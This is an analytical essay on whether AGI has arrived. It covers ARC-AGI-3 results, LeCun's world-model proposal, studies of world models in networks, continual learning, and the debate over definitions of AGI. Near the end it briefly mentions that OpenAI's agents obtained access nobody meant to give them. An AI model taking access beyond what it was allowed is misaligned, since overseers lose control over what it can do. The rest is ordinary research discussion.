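*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the previous year's contest, equates action efficiency with learning efficiency. The two are equivalent only for learning that takes place during the game. The action count excludes what a model learned in training and the reasoning it does between moves. If Astra considered a thousand possible moves before making one, ARC Prize would record a single action.

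ARC Prize's technical report lists data, time, computing power and risk as resources that an intelligent system should save, then explicitly uses the number of actions to stand for all of them. Actions can easily be counted in the same way for people and machines, while there is no obvious way to compare brain activity with computer processing. Counting actions also penalises blind searching.

The most serious omission is training data. Leading models train on trillions of words, which would take a person hundreds of lifetimes to read. Chollet's formula would count against a system only the material that helps with the games, including practice on similar ones. Using private games limits the advantage from prior knowledge but cannot remove it, and ARC Prize has published no estimate of how much relevant knowledge Astra already had. People also come to the test centre with years of experience.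 The result therefore shows that Astra learned these games from fewer moves than the median player, but not that it scores higher than people on Chollet's measure.

Some researchers limit training data directly. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, describes training a small model from scratch on about a thousand puzzles, in an hour and a half on one graphics card. Vakde considers ARC still unsolved as a test of data efficiency, excluding language models and systems that rely on large amounts of artificial data. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, used no neural network. Their program scored 13.3% on public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each, but it relies on hand-written ways of spotting patterns, which would count as priors under Chollet's formula.

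Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted and another $5 per game finished, mostly for their time. It estimates that a player's brain uses less than a tenth of a cent's worth of energy per game, at electricity prices. By Wang's and Bennett's definitions, which include resource use, a person is still far ahead of Astra on these games.

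The need for money and computing power is likely to be temporary. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 75.56 on the contest's public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard with a compressed open model, using one graphics card for nine hours. But Frieder's team built this system for the contest, and its underlying language model had already been trained, so running it on little hardware does not reduce the amount of training data it required.

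### Why ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI

OpenAI said that Astra had effectively reached human parity on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize agrees that Astra surpassed the human baseline and calls this meaningful progress towards generalisation, but does not claim that Astra is AGI. It explains that it had said at the launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, and that the benchmark is narrow because its games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules, definite goals and a single format.

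This refusal follows from ARC Prize's definition of AGI, which covers *any* skill a human can acquire. A system falls short if there is one family of skills that people pick up easily and it does not, and mastering that family would not show that it could learn the rest, such as calming an angry customer or running a building site. ARC Prize was therefore consistent when it cited the gap as evidence against AGI in March and declined to treat its closing as proof of AGI in September.

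The technical report's other argument against AGI has become weaker. According to the report, reasoning models can automate only fields where they have enough background knowledge and their answers can be checked exactly, while human reasoning has no such limits. Astra's success on unfamiliar games is evidence against a strict version of this claim, but it does not refute the claim, because a computer can check whether a player has won and developers can produce endless games for practice.

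The definition's weakness is that no finite number of tests could show that a system meets it. Chollet offered a practical stopping point in December 2024, when he wrote about o3's results and said that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Under this rule, ARC Prize can fairly follow each AI success with a harder benchmark, as long as ordinary people still find it easy.

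The next version may not meet that condition. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027 and aim it at an "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas. In September the foundation was also considering how to test open-ended innovation and *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system improves its own abilities and uses them to make further improvements. A benchmark of everyday inventions, such as a game for a bored child or a way to keep a broken gate shut, would fit the existing definition because ordinary people come up with them. If ARC-AGI-4 instead requires discoveries that few scientists make, or self-improvement that no human has managed, ARC Prize will have changed its target from learning as efficiently as a person to doing what most people cannot.

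## World models, continual learning and agency as missing ingredients

Some researchers think that current AI systems lack a mechanism necessary for general intelligence, and that no test score can make up for its absence. They most often name an internal model of the world, the ability to retain what is learned after release, and the ability to choose goals and check progress towards them.

Many of these ideas appear in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), by the cognitive scientists Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman. They argued that people learn by building causal models to explain what they observe, while neural networks mostly learned to recognise patterns. Children acquire *intuitive physics* early, such as the expectation that an unsupported cup will fall. They also acquire *intuitive psychology*, such as the expectation that other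 people have goals.

Lake and colleagues gave the example of Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. DeepMind's program DQN practised for about 924 hours and still scored less than a tenth as much as a professional gamer who had practised for two. A person who knows the game can also switch at once to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score, whereas DQN would have needed retraining. Lake and colleagues concluded that people learn how the game works and can use that knowledge for any goal.

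GPT-6 Astra has weakened the argument about practice. It learned the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than the median player, though only after vast amounts of earlier training.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of deep learning, gave a related list in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020). He wanted systems that combine neural networks with symbol manipulation, as in algebra or computer code. He also wanted them to have a large store of knowledge, the ability to reason with it, and a model of the current situation that they keep up to date. If such a system read that a man left his keys in his coat and then sent the coat to the cleaner's, it would know that the keys were at the cleaner's too. Current systems partly meet the first requirement, because they can write and run code.

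### LeCun's proposed architecture

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun argues that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours because they already have a *world model*, which predicts how their surroundings will change. For example, someone who has never skidded can still guess what will happen on an icy bend. Self-driving systems need far more practice and are still less reliable.

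LeCun's design has six modules:

- *perception* estimates the current state of the world from sensors;
- the *world model* fills in what the sensors miss and predicts what will happen next, including the results of possible actions;
- the *cost* module calculates how undesirable a state is, using fixed drives and a trainable *critic* that estimates future costs;
- the *actor* proposes sequences of actions;
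- *short-term memory* keeps track of past, present and predicted states and their costs;
- the *configurator* adjusts the other modules to suit the task.

Suppose a car with this design approaches an icy bend. The actor proposes keeping the same speed, the world model predicts a skid, and the cost module gives that future a 9. The actor then proposes braking early, which leads to a predicted cost of 1. The car starts to brake, perception updates the state, and the process begins again. In symbols, the actor looks for the actions that minimise

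C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(s_T)

where *C* is the cost of a state and the world model predicts each state *s* from the previous state and action. Engineers have used this method, called model-predictive control, since the 1950s. The hard part is learning a world model that is good enough for everyday life.

LeCun would train it mostly on video. As Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) points out, a driver needs to predict what nearby cars will do but not the position of every leaf on the roadside trees. His *joint embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA) therefore turns each video clip into an abstract description and makes its predictions there. Training reduces

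error = distance between P(E(x), z) and E(y)

where *x* is one clip, *y* is the next, *E* is the encoder that produces the descriptions, and *P* is the predictor. The variable *z* stands for whatever *x* leaves open, such as whether the car ahead will turn left or right.

An encoder could reduce this error to zero by giving every clip the same description, but it would learn nothing. Training must therefore keep the descriptions informative. It must also limit how much information *z* carries, so that *z* doesn't supply the answer.

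LeCun calls the configurator the most mysterious part of the design because he does not specify how it would break a complex task into smaller goals. He also leaves open whether anyone can train a JEPA with several levels of abstraction from video. He offers a hypothesis about what intelligence requires but does not show that these six modules would be sufficient. LeCun left Meta to pursue the idea at a new company, AMI Labs, which according to Smith (2025) aims to build systems that understand physics and have persistent memory.

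### Why LeCun thinks predicting text is not enough

LeCun gave two main reasons in 2022. First, a language model can assign a probability to every word in its vocabulary because the list is finite, but nobody can do the same for video. Even a black-and-white image of ten by ten pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰. Second, he thought that language models could reason only in very limited ways, and that giving them a new goal while they were running was "essentially impossible".

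The second reason is less convincing now that users can give Astra a goal in a sentence and it can work on it for days, and an internal OpenAI model has solved ten open mathematical problems. LeCun's position in 2026 is narrower. According to the Korea Herald, he said in Seoul in October that text prediction does well in programming and mathematics because their sequences are predictable, but that most information in the real world is much harder to predict. He pointed out that no company has built a fully self-driving car or a robot that can do jobs without training for them.

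In July, LeCun called language models "completely useless, essentially" for video and industrial sensor signals, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026). That is an exaggeration, at least for images, since GPT-5 had already earned some of the visual processing points in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues.

It is also unclear which systems the criticism covers. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says a pure language model cannot plan because it does not search among possible outcomes. He no longer counts a system as pure if it generates many candidate answers and a second network picks the best. If companies keep adding such parts, both LeCun and his opponents could claim any resulting successes as evidence for their views.

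LeCun also compares amounts of data, an argument that Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports. On figures that LeCun often uses, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves have about two million fibres that each carry roughly one byte a second. The child has therefore received

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

A leading language model trained on 30 trillion tokens (pieces of words) at three bytes each has received about 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes of text, which is as much data as a small child has taken in through the eyes.

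But bytes are a poor measure of what there is to learn. By that measure, an hour looking at a wall would count for far more than a physics textbook. Blind children also learn that cups fall and doors open, so large amounts of visual data can't be essential. Joscha Bach, another AGI researcher, draws nearly the opposite lesson. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have and would learn much better from it.

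The newest evidence for LeCun's position is an October 2026 study by LeCun and Randall Balestriero. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (Cadot, 2026) reports their finding that a small model with good data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times as large. This supports LeCun's view that size is not everything, but it would support the case for world models more strongly if the small model could also do something useful that the large one could not.

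LeCun's own examples suggest that he should change his mind if a system built around text prediction learned to drive after about 20 hours of practice, or if a household robot with a language model at its core could clear the table in an unfamiliar kitchen. More success in law exams or mathematics would not count against his view, because he already accepts that language models are useful tools. In Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he calls them a dead end only for reaching human-level AI.

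Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, defended the potential of language models in a debate with LeCun that The Decoder reported. One argument for this side is that a simple training task can require complex abilities. For example, a network may have to work through the physics to reliably predict the last line of a physics solution.

### Whether trained networks form world models

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested this possibility with planets. Johannes Kepler could predict planetary orbits accurately because he knew they were ellipses, but he could not explain them. Isaac Newton's law of gravity explained the ellipses and also applied to other problems. The researchers examined whether a network that learned to predict orbits would find Newton's law.

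They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict where the planets would go next. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet in our solar system, using the true force at 1% of the positions. A network that already used Newton's law should have predicted the forces accurately, but the transformer predicted them poorly. A simple comparison program that had the true masses, positions and velocities did well.

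The researchers also looked for a formula that matched the network's predicted forces. Newton's law is

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where *m₁* and *m₂* are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. Across five samples of solar systems they got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), the force does not depend on distance at all.

The researchers ran a second test with the board game Othello. Different orders of moves can lead to the same board, so a network that keeps track of the board should treat those orders alike. The researchers gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, trained the network further on 100 examples, and checked its labels for other sequences of moves. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on 20 million games scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike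 and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84 on the same measures.

The trained networks still picked a legal move about 90% of the time or more. When the researchers had one type of network reconstruct the board, it often misplaced pieces in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. It had originally been trained to predict moves, and an inaccurate board was often good enough for that.

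*Emergent World Representations* (2023), an earlier Othello study, was more favourable. Kenneth Li and colleagues read the state of the board from a network's internal activity. When they altered that activity as if a piece had changed colour, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. The two results are compatible because a network can use information about the board to choose moves and still fail to use it for a new task.

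In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) revisited the planetary problem and found that the failure depended on the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin like a separate word, so the network had to learn that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001, and did so imperfectly. Liu and colleagues represented coordinates as ordinary numbers and added small random errors to the training data, which taught the network to correct its mistakes.

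They then changed how many past positions the network could see and checked which quantities they could read from its internal activity.

| Past positions available | Force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Given a long history of the planet's positions, the network fitted a curve to its path, much as Kepler did. Given only two positions, which show where the planet is and how fast it is moving, the network calculated something very close to Newton's gravitational force.

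This is good evidence that learning by prediction does not rule out a physical model. But the researchers chose the limit because they already knew that Newton's law needs only two positions. The network with the longer history also predicted future positions more accurately, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have kept the version that fitted ellipses. These networks were small and learned a single subject, while Astra has also trained on physics textbooks, so neither planetary study can show what kind of world model Astra has.

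### Learning after release

A language model's parameters normally stop changing once its developer releases it. In 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that this lack of continual learning was a huge obstacle to using AI in place of office workers. He compared it to teaching the saxophone to a series of pupils who each get one attempt, with the teacher writing notes on what went wrong for the next pupil to read. Nobody would learn to play this way, however good the notes were. Patel has since shortened his forecast for AI that matches the best experts, but his argument about learning on the job doesn't depend on when such AI arrives.

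Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objected more broadly on Patel's podcast that a language model learns to predict what a person would say, while an animal learns what will happen when it acts. The animal finds out whether its prediction was right and can keep learning for life. An AI system that learned this way would not need a separate training phase before release.

LeCun and Sutton agree that predicting text is not enough, but disagree about what should replace it. Sutton co-wrote *Reward is Enough* (2021), which argues that maximising reward could produce all the abilities of intelligence. LeCun objects that a reward is a single number containing little information, so a system that learns mainly from rewards needs a very large number of attempts. He thinks systems should learn mostly by watching.

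Defenders of current methods reply that a system can learn without changing its parameters. It can keep recent work in its context window and store older lessons as notes, much as a person can rely on the minutes of meetings they no longer remember.

This could fail once the context window is full. Suppose an office worker reads, hears and writes 20,000 words a day, or about 27,000 tokens. A context window of a million tokens would fill up in roughly 37 working days, and the system would then have to decide what to keep. Notes work well for facts and procedures, such as a client's address or the steps for closing the monthly accounts, but less well for skills that people find hard to put into words, such as sensing when a client is about to leave.

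Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 support both sides to some extent. It scored much lower when it carried forward only its own notes than when the harness also preserved its hidden reasoning. The notes evidently left out something important, but Astra did not need new parameters to recover it. However, the games took people only minutes, so the results may not carry over to a job that lasts years. GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage relates more directly to Patel's concern, but it is more than a year old.

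Research on changing the parameters has made only partial progress. Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI*, a survey from August, identify *catastrophic forgetting* as a central problem, in which training on a new task damages performance on earlier ones. One remedy, *replay*, mixes old examples into the new training. Another protects the parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks. A well-known version, elastic weight consolidation, minimises

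new-task error + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here *θᵢ* is a parameter, *θᵢ\** is its old value, *Fᵢ* is its importance for earlier tasks, and *λ* sets how strongly the method resists change. Raising *λ* reduces forgetting but also limits how much the model can learn from new tasks.

According to Akinrele and colleagues, such methods help in controlled experiments but do worse when tasks have no clear boundaries, as in most jobs. Old knowledge also doesn't reliably make new learning faster. Other researchers edit single facts inside a model, but facts depend on one another. If an edit changes the name of a company's chief executive, the model may still give the old name when a user asks who signed the latest annual report. Repeated edits can make the model's knowledge less consistent.

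### Choosing goals and checking work

A system with an excellent memory and world model could still do nothing until someone gave it a task. Akinrele and colleagues therefore include goals and self-monitoring in their list of what AI systems lack. The list has five parts, each with three subdivisions, and overlaps with LeCun's design.

| Gap in the 2026 survey | What it includes | Closest part of LeCun's design |
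|---|---|---|
| Persistent state | Lasting memory, revising beliefs, keeping hidden commitments | Short-term memory |
| Goal-directed autonomy | Forming goals, planning, staying on course | Cost, actor and configurator |
| Self-monitoring and control | Noticing errors, judging uncertainty, declining to answer | Partly the configurator |
| Interaction with the environment | World models, tool use, learning from feedback | Perception, world model and actor |
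| Learning and adaptation | Changing behaviour, continual learning, safe updates to knowledge | No separate module, since training runs through several of them |

They agree most closely on world models and planning. Memory is less developed in LeCun's 2022 design, but his later lists add it. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he asked for "systems that have consistent memory" as well as intuitive physics and planning.

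The survey is less useful as evidence about the best current systems because it reviews earlier research and runs no new tests. Its account of planning as fragile over long tasks also fits poorly with Astra's ability to work for days. It counts memory outside the model as a weakness, but people rely on calendars and notebooks too, so external memory is a weakness only where it causes failures.

Akinrele and colleagues say that current systems have no drives of their own and mostly respond to instructions. In LeCun's design, the drives come from the cost module, which engineers could set to favour new situations so that the system would explore without being asked. Astra already explores well enough to work out the aim of an unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 game, but every game already has an aim, and deciding what is worth doing is harder. Mathematicians had already posed the ten problems that OpenAI's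 model solved. When METR's staff asked models to invent tests, they found none of the tests useful.

This suggests that current systems are better at pursuing goals than at choosing them, but not that they need drives. Most employees also get their main goals from someone else. If a system reliably picks good research questions when asked, it has the ability to choose goals, even if it never does so unprompted. Morris and colleagues would count whether it acts unprompted as a matter of autonomy, which they rate on a separate scale.

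Self-monitoring has a clearer link to performance, because an agent that misses an early mistake may waste days of work. Akinrele and colleagues report that small changes to a question's wording can alter a model's stated confidence without changing how often it is right. Noticing an error doesn't help if the system then ignores it, as Claude Haiku did in Turn Bench's farm game. An evaluator can test both abilities by planting an error in a long task and recording whether the system finds it and whether it then changes course.

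### Mechanism and behaviour

Morris and colleagues would judge a system by what it can do, regardless of how it works internally. Those who insist on a particular mechanism reply that a test covers only some situations, and that the mechanism determines how the system behaves in the rest.

Suppose, for example, that a collision suddenly changes a planet's course. The network that fits an ellipse to 100 past positions would still be using mostly positions from the old orbit, so its predictions should be wrong for some time. The network that calculates force uses only the last two positions, so it should recover almost at once. If the two had scored similarly on ordinary orbits, nobody could have predicted from the scores alone which would fail. Liu and colleagues expect networks with the right mechanism to cope better with unfamiliar cases, but they present this as speculation.

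Vafa and colleagues found some direct evidence that knowing how a network organises its knowledge helps to predict where it will struggle. The Othello networks that scored better on their test with random labels also did better on new tasks, such as judging which player had more pieces on the board.

Someone who cares only about behaviour can accept this result, because the test with random labels examined only the network's outputs. With the right test, those outputs showed that the network lacked a proper model of the board. On this view, a missing mechanism is a good reason to design harder tests, and a system that passes them all has whatever it needs.

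Predictions made in advance could help decide between the two positions. If researchers who examined a system's internal workings could predict which tasks it would fail better than people who knew only its past results, mechanism would matter in practice. Past results already provide a strong baseline, since Zhou and colleagues could use a system's past answers to predict its results on unfamiliar benchmarks much better than chance. If systems without the supposed mechanism kept succeeding where its advocates expected failure, that would favour judging by behaviour. LeCun's record is mixed so far. He underestimated how well language models would come to reason, but household robots are still missing.

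A similar trial could test the argument about continual learning. An employer could give the same job for a year to a new human employee and two AI assistants, one with fixed parameters and a large store of notes, the other with parameters that change as it works. If Patel's 2025 argument is right, the assistant with notes would stop improving after a few weeks, while the employee would still be getting better. If that assistant kept pace with the employee all year, the argument would be wrong, at least for that job.

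## The views that AGI is already here or is not one thing

Looking for the missing ingredient of AGI makes sense only if AGI is a definite thing that nobody has built yet. Some researchers think companies had already built it by 2023. Others think the term does not refer to any one thing, so there is no particular ingredient to find.

### The case that language models are already general

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), compare the chatbots of that year with ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was slow and had little memory, but unlike earlier machines, it could be programmed for many kinds of calculation. It now counts as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig expect that ChatGPT and its rivals will likewise be recognized as the first examples of AGI, even though they invent citations and make mistakes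 in simple arithmetic.

They find these models general in five ways: the topics they cover, the tasks they attempt, the kinds of data they handle, the languages they use, and their ability to follow instructions for a new task. The last matters most to the argument, because a narrow program does only the tasks its engineers chose, even if there are a hundred of them. With these models, a user can invent the word "equiantonyms" for opposites with the same number of letters, such as "rise" and "fall", and ask for more, though nobody trained the model to do this.

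In 2026 Agüera y Arcas gave Musser a reason why training on text could have this effect. He called language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader ability. To predict the next word reliably, a model needs knowledge of the world as well as grammar. Some patients with brain damage lose their language but can still play chess or compose music. He argued that language and reasoning are not so cleanly separated in language models.

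Agüera y Arcas separates generality from level of ability. This works if generality means the range of tasks a system can attempt, but less well if it means the range a system can do to a given standard, which is how Morris and colleagues define it. Suppose a system beats the bottom tenth of skilled adults on 95 tasks out of 100, the median adult on 60 and the top tenth on 15. How general the system is then depends on the standard chosen.

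Morris and colleagues rated the same generation of chatbots as "Emerging AGI", so the main disagreement is whether Emerging AGI is a kind of AGI or a stage before it.

### Whether critics ask more of machines than of people

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) make a similar case for newer models in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in Nature. They use an informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and argue that critics apply it unfairly. People judge one another's intelligence from conversation and problem solving, without examining anyone's brain. Everyone has gaps in their knowledge and sometimes misremembers things with complete confidence. If general intelligence required being expert in everything and never making a mistake, no individual human would have it.

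*Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reports several replies to objections against the view that AGI is already here, including some that readers quote in the comments. One objection is that language models don't set their own goals. The reply is that the Oracle of Delphi would count as intelligent even though it answered only when asked. Another objection is that models have no bodies, and the reply is that Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. A third reply is that needing more training data does not make a system less intelligent, because a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year. Chollet would disagree, because he judges intelligence by how efficiently a system learns.

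Most people would fail DeepMind's requirement that a system match the typical person on all ten faculties, so the comparison with individual people is a strong objection to it. The objection is weaker against requirements that nearly every adult meets, such as long-term memory storage. GPT-5 scored zero on this, whereas most adults can remember next week what a colleague told them today.

David Duffy, a commenter on the post, compares such gaps to neurological conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome, which severely impairs memory. He does not think these conditions stop a person from being generally intelligent. That seems right in the everyday sense of the term. But someone who could not form new memories would struggle to hold most jobs, so a system could be generally intelligent in this sense and still unable to replace an office worker.

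The philosopher Daniel Story found an inconsistency in Chen and colleagues' argument. They define general intelligence by human tasks, some of which involve moving about, but later call the demand for a body an "anthropocentric bias". They could limit the definition to tasks that people do with words and symbols, but their claim would then be narrower.

Tim Maudlin, another philosopher, rejects inferring intelligence from behaviour altogether. He argues that a machine could pass any written test without being intelligent if it looked up its answers in a table that listed a good reply to every possible message. Such a table could never exist, because a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces allows about 10⁹⁴ messages just 20 pieces long, and the visible universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin accepts this but says it doesn't affect the conceptual point.

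The table shows that giving good answers does not, by definition, make something intelligent. But it gives little reason to doubt the intelligence of a particular language model, which is far too small to store a reply to everything and must work many replies out. Maudlin's argument about evidence is better. A shopper can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but should look more closely after learning that people have been making convincing imitations. Similarly, developers train models on human writing, so a human-sounding answer from a model is weaker evidence of intelligence than the same answer from a person. This justifies asking for more evidence, such as results on new problems, but Maudlin goes further and says that no amount of good output would be enough by itself.

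Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, one of the replies published in Nature, argues that language models are less mysterious than people. Nobody fully understands how the mind produces intelligent behaviour, but engineers know that language models work by predicting tokens, and Vannacci considers this enough to explain what they do. On this view, researchers could establish AGI only by finding behaviour that token prediction could not fully explain.

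This standard oddly excludes any machine that its makers understand completely, however capable it is. "Predicting tokens" also describes a model's training and output better than it describes the calculations that produce that output. For example, the planetary networks of Liu and colleagues all learned to predict positions but used different calculations.

Gary Marcus and two co-authors, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, also replied in Nature. A longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argues that Chen and colleagues have weakened the original idea of AGI, which required flexible competence in unfamiliar situations. It gives the example of pigeons that learned to recognize people in photographs, even new ones, though nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason flexibly about other things.

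Their most useful evidence is a study in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The two groups often reached the same verdict, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident answers. A test that scored only the verdicts would have missed this difference.

As further evidence, they wrote that models struggle with long tasks and had solved open mathematical problems only in isolated cases, mostly by recombining known techniques. Astra's days-long jobs and the ten open problems that OpenAI's internal model solved have since weakened both claims. Their doubts about reliability have held up better, since even Claude Fable 5.2 fell short on more than half of the Remote Labor Index.

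### The case that there is no one thing to find

Chen and colleagues assume that people have general intelligence. They set aside the view that nothing does, calling it too disconnected from most discussion of AI. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Daily Nous, thinks this is the key step. Turing had a precise idea of a universal computer, which can run any other computer's program, but Easwaran doubts that Turing would have applied the idea to intelligence.

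*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) describes a related position, pluralism, which holds that different forms of intelligence may be too unlike each other to rank on one scale. The correlations between AI systems' test scores are some evidence against a strict version of this view, at least for comparisons among language models, but they do not show that people and models belong on the same scale.

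Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to AGI as a goal for research. They compare intelligence to health, which also involves a judgment about what is worth having. Even Legg and Hutter's neutral-looking formula depends on the judgments that intelligence means gaining reward and that simpler environments should count for more. Hendrycks and colleagues made a similar judgment when they gave speed as many points as mathematics.

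Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also warn of "generality debt", in which people rely on a tool's flexibility to put off difficult decisions. A hospital might buy a general chatbot without deciding which questions it should answer or who would check the answers. Somebody has to make these decisions eventually, and they may be more expensive by then. The researchers want other disciplines and the people affected to help choose the specific goals that would replace AGI.

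Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, focus on AGI's consequences. *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil, 2025) contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb, which everyone could see had worked and which affected the war almost immediately. They argue that AGI has no comparable moment, because no particular level of ability brings sweeping change and because businesses take decades to reorganise around a new technology. On this view, announcements like those of September 2026 should not change anyone's plans.

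Narayanan and Kapoor sort definitions of AGI into three kinds and find a fault in each:

- Definitions based on *impact*, such as OpenAI's, describe the world as well as the system. An AI system can't outperform medical researchers at their whole job if nobody lets it run experiments on patients.
- Definitions based on a system's *internals* are hard to test, and AI may transform the economy long before it thinks like a person.
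- Definitions based on *behaviour* usually rely on benchmarks, which developers can learn to beat without making a system useful.

Narayanan and Kapoor also separate capability, which belongs to a system, from power, which depends on what people allow it to do. A very capable model with no access to a company's bank account cannot empty it. The distinction is sound, although a capable system may get access that nobody meant to give it, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor allow one important exception to their argument, which is that the effects might be sudden if AI systems could rapidly improve themselves. They want early warnings of this, but say that definitions of AGI would not provide them, since a system could meet a definition without being close to improving itself.

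In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) call AGI a vague promise of abundance that helps technology companies attract private and public money while avoiding accountability. They cite the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, who suggested that people need not worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI would solve climate change. A politician who accepted this would be treating a machine that does not exist as a reason to delay cutting emissions.

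This is a good reason to ask for evidence when a company announces AGI. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also point to their opponents' motives, attributing some of the reluctance to recognise AGI to fears about jobs and a wish to keep humans special. Either explanation could be right about people's motives, but neither can establish what a system can do or whether AGI is here.

### A formal argument that generality is relative

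Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, tries to prove mathematically that no system is an AGI in itself. The definition has nine conditions, including breadth, transfer from one task to another, and accurate confidence. Breadth requires

P(score ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

where *θ* is the pass mark, *δ* is the share of tasks the system may fail, and *P* is the probability when someone draws a task at random. That probability depends on the *task distribution*, or how often each kind of task comes up.

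Suppose a system passes 95% of short written tasks and 40% of long projects, and the definition allows it to fail 20% of the time. If four-fifths of the tasks are short, it passes

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 40% = 84%

and meets the condition. If half are short, it passes 67.5% and doesn't. Majumdar's main theorem is that a system can count as an AGI under one distribution and not under another. From this Majumdar concludes that "this system is an AGI" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the distribution, along with the scoring and the resources allowed.

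The proof compares a world containing only a task that a system does well with a world containing only a task that it does badly, and sets the pass mark between the two scores. By this method, a chess program would satisfy the breadth condition in a world where every task is chess, although Majumdar intends that condition to rule out skill in a single domain. The proof also does not show that the system meets the other conditions, such as transfer. It therefore shows that extreme choices of distribution can change the verdict on breadth, but not that reasonable choices must. For example, a system that passed 95% of every kind of human task would pass 95% of any mixture of them.

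Majumdar also claims that "arbitrarily small" changes in the distribution can make a system lose its status, but the theorem requires a change larger than the permitted failure rate. Suppose a system is allowed to fail 10% of tasks and actually fails 2%. If an examiner replaced 1% of the tasks with ones the system always fails, its failure rate would rise to about 3%, still within the limit. The examiner would have to replace more than 8% to change the verdict. A related proof about robustness has a step that is valid only if the definition allows no failures.

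In another result, Majumdar applies Rice's theorem to certification. Under this theorem, no program can inspect every possible program and always decide correctly how it will behave. Even where the theorem applies, it rules out only a universal certifier, so examiners can still test one system. If the definition used a finite list of tasks with a time limit on each, they could run the system on all of them.

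### Precise definitions and vague goals

A definition can avoid the relativity argument by requiring a minimum score on every task that people can do, which makes the frequency of each task irrelevant. Majumdar concedes that this is formally sound, but objects that no system could pass every conceivable task and that adding one hard task could change the verdict. The first objection does not apply if the list includes only tasks that some person has done. The second is true, but people who want a system that can do everything a person can would want a single failure to change the verdict.

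This definition stays coherent however uneven progress is. Under it, a system that is superhuman on 999 tasks and hopeless at one is clearly not yet AGI. Someone still has to write the list of tasks and choose the pass marks, but that is a practical difficulty.

Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the October 2025 definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, has since doubted that AGI will be the next big breakthrough, because AI's abilities are so jagged. According to Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026), he warned that AI might already have dangerous capabilities while remaining weak elsewhere. A system that could help make a weapon but could not fold laundry would be dangerous without meeting a definition of AGI that required it to do every human task.

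Defenders of AGI as a goal can reply that research often progresses towards goals that nobody has defined exactly. Doctors disagree about what counts as a cure for cancer, which is many diseases, but seeking one has still led to better treatments. Chollet's broad idea of intelligence likewise led to puzzles and games that measure something specific. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues could answer that most of the progress in both cases came from pursuing specific goals. They admit that better definitions might avoid some of the problems they describe, but think that the word "AGI" would still attract hype.

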